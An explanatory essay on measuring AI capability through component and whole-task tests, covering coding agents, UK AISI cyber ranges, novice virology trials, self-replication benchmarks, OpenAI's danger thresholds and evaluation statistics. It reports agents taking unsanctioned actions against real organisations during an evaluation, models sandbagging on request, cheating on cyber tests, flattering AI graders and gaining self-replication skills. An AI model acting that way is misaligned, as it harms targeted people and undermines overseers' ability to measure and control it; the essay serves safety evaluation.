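Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Further improvements in coding soon stop helping much. If the agents wrote all the code instantly, the other 64 hours would remain, and the team could make only 56% more releases. (The 36 hours are invented to match the result. Since 180% was the largest increase in coding activity, they are not an estimate of how programmers spend their time.)

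A review queue could produce the same figures. Suppose a team used to finish 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check at most 13. If agents raise output to 28 changes a week, the team can release only 13, again 30% more than before, and the queue grows by 15 every week. Hiring another reviewer would then increase releases immediately, but writing code even faster would not.

Teams could clear such a queue by checking less carefully, which would probably let more mistakes through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a collapse in quality, but the same share of twice as many changes is about twice as many reversals to deal with.

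The absence of reversals does not contradict the finding that agents' changes need more fixes, because a programmer who finds a small fault will usually repair it, and will revert the change only if it is doing serious harm or is hard to repair. It also does not show that users wanted the new features. The number of changes is a weak measure of output when managers have set a target for it, because a developer can split one change into two.

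Research laboratories have the same difficulty judging how much AI speeds up their own progress. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

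Yet in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements may be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do much of the work and still only keep progress from slowing. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to progress that the October report did not cover. The report is better evidence about the rate of progress up to October because it compares a measured trend with its earlier values, whereas Kavukcuoglu described a cause without giving a measurement.

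### Missing skills and other causes of delay

In measuring capability, the reason a piece of work was not finished matters as much as the fact that it wasn't. Suppose the clinic's booking program is still not in use three weeks after an agent delivered it. The program may book two patients into the same slot, which is a fault in the agent's work. But the manager may not have had time to try it, or the clinic may be waiting for a committee that must approve any new software. Either of these would have delayed a perfect program just as long, so neither is evidence that the agent lacks a skill.

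Unclear requirements are harder to classify. The manager may reject the program because parents cannot use it to book for their children, which the request never mentioned. A capable agent should have noticed this need if the clinic's records, which it could read, were full of such bookings. But if nothing available to the agent mentioned them, a human programmer would have made the same mistake or asked. METR checked the 18 tasks in its first study for this problem and judged that none required private information. Some requirements in FrontierCode are deliberately unstated, but an agent is supposed to be able to infer them from the request and the existing code.

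Testers can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. They could state the missing requirement and let the agent start again. If it now succeeds, it could do the work but had not recognised the requirement. If it still fails, they could supply a correct version of the step where it went wrong and see whether it can finish. They would also need to repeat the original task unchanged, since some agents succeed on a second attempt with no new information.

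Companies could learn more from their existing records if they separated working time from waiting time. The meaning of DeepMind's figure of 88%, for instance, depends on whether people had to correct the agents' mistakes or mostly told the agents which of several sound designs the company preferred. The most useful record would note why a person stepped in and whether the agent could have continued without them.

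## Can component tests show whether an AI system is dangerous?

Safety testers also want to know whether an AI system can complete a whole task, but the tasks that worry them are harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a virus. They cannot give the system the real task, and even a simulation carries some risk. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Testers therefore rely heavily on component tests, which are unit tests of the separate skills that a harmful task would need.

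### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Failure on one component rules out success at the whole task only if the component is necessary, nobody and nothing else can supply it, and the tester has seen the candidate's best performance. Suppose the police want to know whether a suspect could have burgled a house. The burglar had to learn when the owners were away, get inside and switch off the alarm. Failing a lock-picking test clears the suspect only if there was no open window, no accomplice had a key, and the suspect tried their best on the test.

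Passing all three tests would not prove that the suspect could have done it either. The list may leave out an obstacle, such as the dog. The parts may also not work together. For example, someone who needs two minutes to switch off an alarm will pass a test with no time limit but fail in a house where the alarm rings after 30 seconds.

Human help matters more when assessing an AI system's danger than when assessing its ability to do ordinary work. An employer may count a job as unfinished if a person has to do one step of it, but an attacker may be willing to do that step.

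It is also hard to be sure that a test has shown the most a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its isolated exercises so that results stay comparable over time, and that this understates what the models can do. A better scaffold can also raise scores. A model might even underperform on purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes do this when prompted to, but found no evidence that any had attempted it spontaneously.

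A pass can also be misleading, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut has not shown that it has the skill. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Even a low success rate may be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works only 2% of the time, someone who could make 100 independent attempts without being caught would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

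### Isolated exercises and simulated networks

AISI tests models' hacking skills separately and together. In some exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In a simulated network, called a cyber range, it has to carry an attack through many steps on several machines.

The Last Ones, a network of about 20 machines, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. No model had completed it before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025.

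Mythos Preview could not complete another network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its industrial skills. A month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

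By then, the isolated exercises could hardly distinguish the best models. Six of the exercises would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Yet GPT-5.5 failed most of its attempts at The Last Ones, which required linking many steps into an attack on a network. Long isolated exercises were therefore a poor substitute for testing a multi-step attack, although the comparison rests on six exercises and one network.

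Weaker models allow a clearer comparison because their exercise scores were below the maximum. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 isolated exercises, at all four levels of difficulty. On the network The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the network. A tester who had seen only the exercise scores would have overestimated how far each open model would get in an attack.

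GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. Testers could find out by completing that step for the model and letting it continue. AISI also considered the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a route built in for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive research and has stronger protections. The government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to test whether a model can find its own way through a network with "no intentionally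 planted route to compromise".

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

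The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. Success therefore required much of what a synoptic test is supposed to add, including choosing skills, joining steps and working in an unfamiliar setting.

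The result still depends on the test conditions, which *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists in detail. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test does not show what an ordinary user could get them to do. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. In a real company, defenders would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and stop it.

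An error in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy therefore did not test that step, and an attacker who needed it would have to accomplish it some other way. The error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network and presumably had the same advantage.

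Other conditions make it hard to apply the result to real companies. The network was small and used no cloud services, although most organisations now depend on them. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. These differences probably made the attack easier. But the network also lacked real users and the neglected old equipment that accumulates in a real company, both of which can give attackers a way in. Zorz notes that AISI's evaluators also thought a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

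### Did the exercise scores forecast the change?

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in several ways. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers isolated tasks in three areas, multi-stage attack scenarios, and FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The table also includes AISI's results on Zero Energy.

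| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Scenarios with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was so good at two of the three kinds of isolated task that its successor could improve by only 6 and 15 points. Scores on the third kind hardly changed. Nobody could have inferred from these results that the success rate on the scenarios would more than double, or that Zero Energy would go from never solved to always solved.

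GPT-6 Astra did better on the scenarios than on the isolated tasks about avoiding detection. If every scenario had required that skill at the tested difficulty, and the model had no other way to avoid detection, it could not have succeeded in more than 52% of them. So a tester who assumed the skill was necessary, and took the low score as a limit on the danger, would have been wrong about these scenarios. The skill may matter much more against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

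FrontierCyber gave more warning. Like Zero Energy, it had no planted route, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results on it left plenty of room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed most of the medium and hard ones. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". Irregular concluded that the capabilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

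This finding is compatible with AISI's result if "fully hardened" means a higher standard than Zero Energy met. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, but it had no defenders, lacked one standard protection and gave the models extra access. A network can also follow good security practice and still be open to attack by a route that its designers overlooked. A reader who saw only one of the two findings could easily get the wrong idea of what GPT-6 Astra can do.

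AISI's earlier results had not led it to expect the change either. In a post that Constantin quotes, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests and that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI already had results from simulated networks by then, so whole-task tests do not automatically give good forecasts. A model's success on a weakly defended network with a planted route may not show whether it can solve a network without one.

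Trends are another way to forecast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the isolated exercises that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exercises showed that models were improving quickly and that the pace might be increasing, which is useful to a government deciding how soon to prepare, but they could not be used to predict which model would be the first to break into a particular kind of network.

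GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't show whether the model came close to finishing or barely started. AISI learns more on The Last Ones by counting completed steps. A rise from 16 steps to 22 shows progress even when most runs still fail, and if a model always stops at the same step, testers know which step to examine.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

A language model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but it cannot physically do an experiment, so testers in biology have mostly asked how much a model could help a person.

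The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts correctly answered only 21.1% of the 107 questions that do not require images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own language model. A model could therefore score twice as high as the experts and still get most of these questions wrong. The Beam report treats the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", and distinguishes this from the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

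Results on tasks closer to laboratory work are mixed. Models overtook people with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in 2024. They can also help non-experts write laboratory instructions. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus. The odds that the instructions were feasible were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have.

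But AISI also found that models in 2025 could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, and still struggled to design one from start to finish. One reason was that they joined the sequences in the wrong order. A test of retrieval alone would not have revealed this problem.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters, and Hong and colleagues chose them partly for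 their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that models lowered the completion rate, and there is no sign that they raised it.

But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

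Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for novices using these models, but weak evidence against a small one.

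### A person with a model

The trial measures people and models working together, while the written test measures a model answering questions written by experts. An expert knows what to ask and may notice a bad answer, but a novice whose cultured cells are dying may not know which details to mention or whether the model's advice is sensible.

The participants' records give some idea of where the help fell short. In the DNA task, models often supplied wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the right ones about as often. About 40% of people with models never gave one an image. People who used models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

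Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks without any model, so a model's knowledge of virology was not necessary for success. Someone using a model that scored zero on the Virology Capabilities Test could still look things up. A high score shows that a model could supply knowledge, but the score matters much less if the user's main difficulty is working with their hands or recognising a mistake.

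A trained biologist who already has good laboratory technique but does not know how to solve one unfamiliar problem might gain a great deal from a correct answer. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so they did not measure this.

The trial also did not test a whole project. Each task was a unit test, though it took much more practical work than a written question. Participants did the tasks separately, so they did not have to carry one piece of work through from beginning to end. They worked in a fully equipped, stocked laboratory, and some of the work was simplified. Completing every task would not have shown that a person could set up a laboratory and finish a complete project.

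Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results of their trial as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. Most of the trial took place before the release of GPT-5, and participants received only four hours of training in using language models. Later models may give more help, and people may become better at using them.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that beginners can manage difficult laboratory work with a language model's help. This does not necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues' trial, in which some novices also succeeded, including some without a model. Measuring how much a model adds also requires knowing how many people would have succeeded without it.

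### Could an AI system copy itself?

A system that copied itself without human help would have to gain access to another computer, transfer its weights there, get them running and keep its access. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark meant to detect these abilities as they emerge. Testing each ability separately lets researchers track progress before a model has them all, and without letting a model spread.

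Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60%. AISI still judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources, as Transformer reports.

The two statements are consistent. Suppose a model succeeds 75% of the time on each of four necessary abilities and never on a fifth. Its average is 60%, but it cannot replicate on its own. If a year later it succeeds on the fifth half the time, its average will have risen only to 70%, but replication will have become possible for the first time. Anyone using these tests as a warning should therefore watch the weakest necessary ability more closely than the average.

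A person could also supply the missing part. If someone rents a computer and gives the model the password, the model no longer needs to obtain a computer itself. The failures AISI described are reassuring if a system has to act alone, but much less so if a person is willing to help it.

The tests also do not show whether a model would try to copy itself. When AISI published these results, it had not yet seen models attempt this spontaneously. Judging the danger requires evidence about both a model's abilities and whether it would try, because a model with all the necessary abilities might never use them for this purpose, and one without them would probably fail if it tried.

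### How OpenAI defines critical danger

AI companies have to use such evidence to make decisions about releasing and protecting models. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model can reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

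A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for critical danger either by being extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which is one component of many attacks, or by carrying out a whole attack. OpenAI can therefore treat a model as critically dangerous before it can complete a full attack. A model that can complete attacks also qualifies, even if it is not exceptional at finding flaws in every kind of system.

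OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", below the Critical threshold. The model scored 94% and 85% in two areas of Irregular's isolated tasks, and those results alone might have made the rating seem too low. Its 27% score on the scenarios and its failures on Zero Energy fit High better than Critical.

OpenAI's preliminary conclusion was that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Under this standard, testers must show that a model is below the threshold, and failing to show this does not prove that the model is above it. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several new flaws in widely used software, including a database system and a browser component, but did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges. These results neither rule out nor establish that the model meets the component part of the definition.

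Zero Energy is more relevant to the part about whole attacks, because the models received only a goal and had to find their own route. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results are strong evidence that the models can combine the necessary skills, but they come from one simulated network that nobody was defending. A company arguing for the lower rating would have to show that the models would reliably have failed against active defenders or at the first break-in, which the setup error let them skip.

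In 2024, AISI published a template for arguments of this kind, for use in showing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The template covers part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument was easier to make when the best models could barely do beginners' exercises. Models now pass most of the isolated tests, so a developer can rarely point to a missing skill and has to rely on safeguards and on evidence of how the model performs against a defended network.

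## What can a final test miss, and how should the two kinds be combined?

Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, but every run attacked the same network, which had taken five months to build. Most tests of whole tasks are similarly narrow, because each task takes so long to write, run and mark that testers can include only a few.

### How much can twelve tasks show?

Suppose an agent completes half the tasks in a test. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger body of work, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is about

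1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 12 tasks the margin is 28 percentage points, so the agent's true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. With 400 tasks it is 5 points, and the range is 45% to 55%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors, which are multiplied by 1.96 to get the margin, are 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations. A true margin of 10 points would then be reported as 4 to 6. This can happen when questions are related, for example when several concern the same passage. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error.

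A tester comparing two agents can learn more from the same number of tasks by giving both agents the same ones. Suppose agent A completes 220 of 400 tasks and agent B completes 200. If they attempted different tasks, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 7 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose they attempted the same tasks, and both succeeded on 190 and both failed on 170. Their results differed on the other 40, and A succeeded on 30 of those. The margin of error falls to 3 points, so A is probably better at this kind of work.

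### Why repeated runs are not enough

It is tempting to improve a 12-task test by running each task ten times, which gives 120 results. But an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the second result adds less information than a result on a new task would. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a formula from survey statistics for the size of this problem:

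design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of separate tasks, each run once, that would give an equally precise estimate.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests a realistic value of ρ. If the model had an even chance on each of the rest, ρ would be 0.67. Ten runs on each of 12 tasks would then have a design effect of 7, so the 120 results would be as informative as single runs on about 17 different tasks, and the margin would fall only from 28 points to 24. Even unlimited runs on the 12 tasks would be equivalent to single runs on only 18. A single run on each of 120 different tasks would reduce the margin to 9 points.

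Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. A clinic that gives an agent the same job every morning needs to know whether the agent will succeed every time.

### The cost of a longer test

Psychologists have a formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, for how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. On a scale where perfect reliability is 1, if a test has reliability r and becomes k times as long, then

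new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For a 12-task test with a reliability of 0.60, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 0.86 |
| 72 | 0.90 |

Raising the reliability to 0.90 would require 60 new tasks. At the 40 hours per task that maintainers spent on FrontierCode, writing them would take 2,400 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. Running the agents also costs money. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one model's runs on a set of unfamiliar games cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, depending on the settings.

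The formula assumes that the new tasks measure the same ability as the old ones, and measure it equally well. Testers who write slight variations on existing tasks will gain less reliability than the formula predicts. Reliability is also lower when the agents are closely matched, as current rivals usually are.

Unit tests are usually much easier to lengthen than synoptic tests, because a tester can write hundreds of short questions on one skill and a program can often mark them.

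### What one score leaves out

The games in that example come from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its moves. It can go wrong at any of these, and its score does not show where. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To learn how the models had reached those scores, the foundation had to go through 160 recordings of their actions and reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A unit test could have narrowed the search, for example by giving the model the rules and the goal and asking only for a plan.

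An overall score can also hide a serious weakness that rarely comes up. Suppose an agent writes booking programs for clinics and always mishandles the change to summer time, which 5% of the programs must handle. It could still complete the other 95% of the jobs. A random sample of 12 jobs would have a 54% chance of including none that involve the clock change, so the tester might never see the fault. A unit test with 20 questions about clock changes would reveal it.

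A whole-task test does not cover some weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wants. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, ARC-AGI-3 could not have shown the problem, because its games avoid language and no user asks for anything.

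Whole tasks are harder to mark, too, and testers increasingly use language models as judges. A tester can correct for a judge's errors by checking some of its decisions against those of experts. If the judge accepts a share s of good work and a share f of bad work, then

true success rate = (share accepted − f) / (s − f).

If a judge accepts 95% of good work and 15% of bad work, and it accepts 40% of an agent's submissions, the agent's true success rate is about 31%. But the judge may accept a larger share of bad work from a new model than from the models used to check it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted far too many projects by newer models. Testers therefore need to check the judge again for each new model.

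### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another. The scores in the table come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Claude Fable 5.2's second figure, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't name the setup, but its figures for the other two models match those for the providers' setups.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider's models |
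|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setups differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The setup adapted for OpenAI's models also keeps their hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

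Memory also made a large difference to the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On the standard setup, it scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on its reasoning level. With OpenAI's setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. The model could explore and plan very well when it did not have to rely on its own notes, but a tester who had tried only the standard setup at the "low" level might have concluded that it was poor at one or both.

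In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that the official test had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by discarding its reasoning and cutting off old context, which the products people use don't do. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both arguments have merit. A shared setup treats every model alike, but it can still suit some better than others because developers train their models to work with particular kinds of memory.

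ARC Prize now reports the two results separately because they measure different things. The adapted score is more useful to someone who will use a model through its maker's software. The standard score is more relevant to a programmer who wants to switch between models in one simple scaffold, though only if that scaffold handles memory much as the standard test does. For someone assessing danger, the highest score from any setup is the most relevant, since an attacker can choose the setup that works best.

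Comparisons between models should use one kind of setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with its adapted score of 99.9%, although it scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software, the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup, so the improvement there was 55 points. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Sol's standard score would put it at 92. The adapted scores in the table are also too close to the maximum to be much help in judging which model is best, while the standard scores are more than 10 points apart.

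### An experiment to find where the loss occurs

The two setups on ARC-AGI-3 show that memory affects performance, but OpenAI's setup changes two features at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A company that wants to know why its agent fails needs to change one condition at a time.

Suppose the company makes booking programs and has 400 past requests from clinics. It divides each job into four parts: listing the rules in the request, designing the records, writing the code, and checking the program against the rules. It then tests the agent in four stages:

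1. The agent does each part separately, starting from correct versions of the earlier parts.
2. The agent does the whole job from its own results, with a list of the parts in the right order.
3. The agent gets only the request and decides for itself what to do and when.
4. The agent again gets only a request, but from an unfamiliar kind of business, such as a ferry company that assigns lorries to decks. The jobs have the same underlying structure as the clinics' jobs.

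The first three stages use the same requests. This is fair because a model with fixed weights can start each attempt afresh, whereas pupils would remember the requests. Every stage uses the same scaffold and tools, and the agent gets one attempt at each job. In the first stage, the four parts share the time and tokens that a whole job would get. The company includes the rest of the job's material in the prompt for each part, because a longer prompt can itself make a step harder, as the arithmetic experiments with long lists showed.

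Before it starts, the company should write down its prediction rule and the largest loss it will ignore, say 5 points. Here, the predicted score is the share of requests on which the agent got all four separate parts right. This is better than multiplying the four average success rates, because it allows for some requests being harder than others.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses two further checks that would help here. One compares a model with itself, so any apparent difference must be due to chance. The other includes a change with a known effect, to confirm that the test can detect it. For the first check, the company could run the second stage twice. For the second, it could run the stage again with a step missing from the list and an instruction not to add steps.

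Suppose the experiment gives these invented results:

| Stage | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the separate parts | 82% |
| Whole job, order supplied | 81% |
| Whole job, order left to the agent | 61% |
| Unfamiliar business, order left to the agent | 55% |

The first drop is 1 point. If its margin of error is 3 points, the true loss is probably no more than 4 points, which is below the limit of 5. The company can then conclude that the agent is good at carrying its results from one part to the next. The lack of a significant difference would not be enough to show this, because even a large loss may not be significant in a very small test.

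Most of the loss comes when the agent has to decide what to do. The score falls by 20 points, or 80 jobs, although the requests and the skills needed are the same. The company should read the records of those jobs. If the agent delivered 60 of the programs without checking them, telling it to check might raise the score by up to 15 points, and the company can test this on new requests.

The last drop is harder to interpret because each part may also be more difficult for ferries. The company should therefore test the four parts separately on the ferry requests. Suppose the agent gets all four right on 76% of ferry requests, compared with 82% of clinic requests. That drop would be about as large as the drop on the whole job, so there would be no sign that the agent finds it harder to combine the parts in an unfamiliar business.

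Another agent might lose its 20 points at the second stage. A list of steps would not help, since it already had one. The company might instead give it each part in a separate call. This greatly improved the results when researchers taught small models pairs of artificial skills.

Results for one agent do not show where agents in general lose most. To support a general claim, researchers would need to test many models and count models as well as tasks. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a statistical test that should give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12%.

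### Three ways to use the scores

A tester could follow the Scottish Higher's old pattern by setting minimum scores on unit tests and ranking the AI agents that meet them by their results on whole tasks. The alternatives are to average all the scores or to drop the unit tests. The choice can decide which agent wins, as these invented scores for the clinic's work show:

| Test | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
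|---|---|---|---|
| Reading requests | 95% | 85% | 98% |
| Designing records | 95% | 80% | 97% |
| Writing code | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| Protecting patients' privacy | 55% | 85% | 97% |
| Whole jobs | 70% | 62% | 45% |
| Average of all five | 82% | 79% | 87% |

Averaging all the scores puts R first, although it completes the fewest whole jobs, because the four unit tests together count four times as much as the whole jobs. Ranking by whole jobs alone puts P first, because few of those jobs test privacy. Requiring at least 75% on every unit test eliminates P, and Q then ranks above R because it completes more whole jobs.

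The clinic should probably choose Q. A company that wants a similar program for booking tennis courts might reasonably prefer P if the program stores no sensitive information. Minimum scores make sense only for skills that the job needs and that the agent cannot replace with a tool or another method. For example, an agent that is bad at mental arithmetic but always uses a calculator should not fail because of its arithmetic.

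Setting too many minimum scores causes trouble even when every skill matters. If a competent agent has a 5% chance of failing each of ten unit tests through bad luck, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Resits reduce this problem, but they give weak agents more chances to pass by luck, and Scottish teachers described continual reassessment as a burden. Testers can reduce both unlucky failures and lucky passes by setting few minimums, making those tests long, and using new questions for any resit.

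Unit tests used for diagnosis don't need a pass mark. The tester can run the whole tasks first and then test only the skills that the failures seem to involve. Keeping the scores is important because a record of passes alone would be as uninformative as the Scottish unit results were.

Averaging is most useful when nobody has a particular job in mind, as with a general index of progress. Unit scores can also improve an estimate of whole-task performance when there are few whole tasks, but they should not simply be given equal weight with the whole-task result. Suppose an agent completes 6 of 12 tasks, or 50%, with a standard error of 14.4 points. A formula based on other agents' results predicts 65% from this agent's unit scores, with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, weighting each figure by the inverse square of its standard error gives an estimate of 60% and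 reduces the margin of error from 28 points to 16. The prediction gets about twice as much weight as the direct result because it is more precise. The estimate will be misleading if the agent differs from those used to make the formula.

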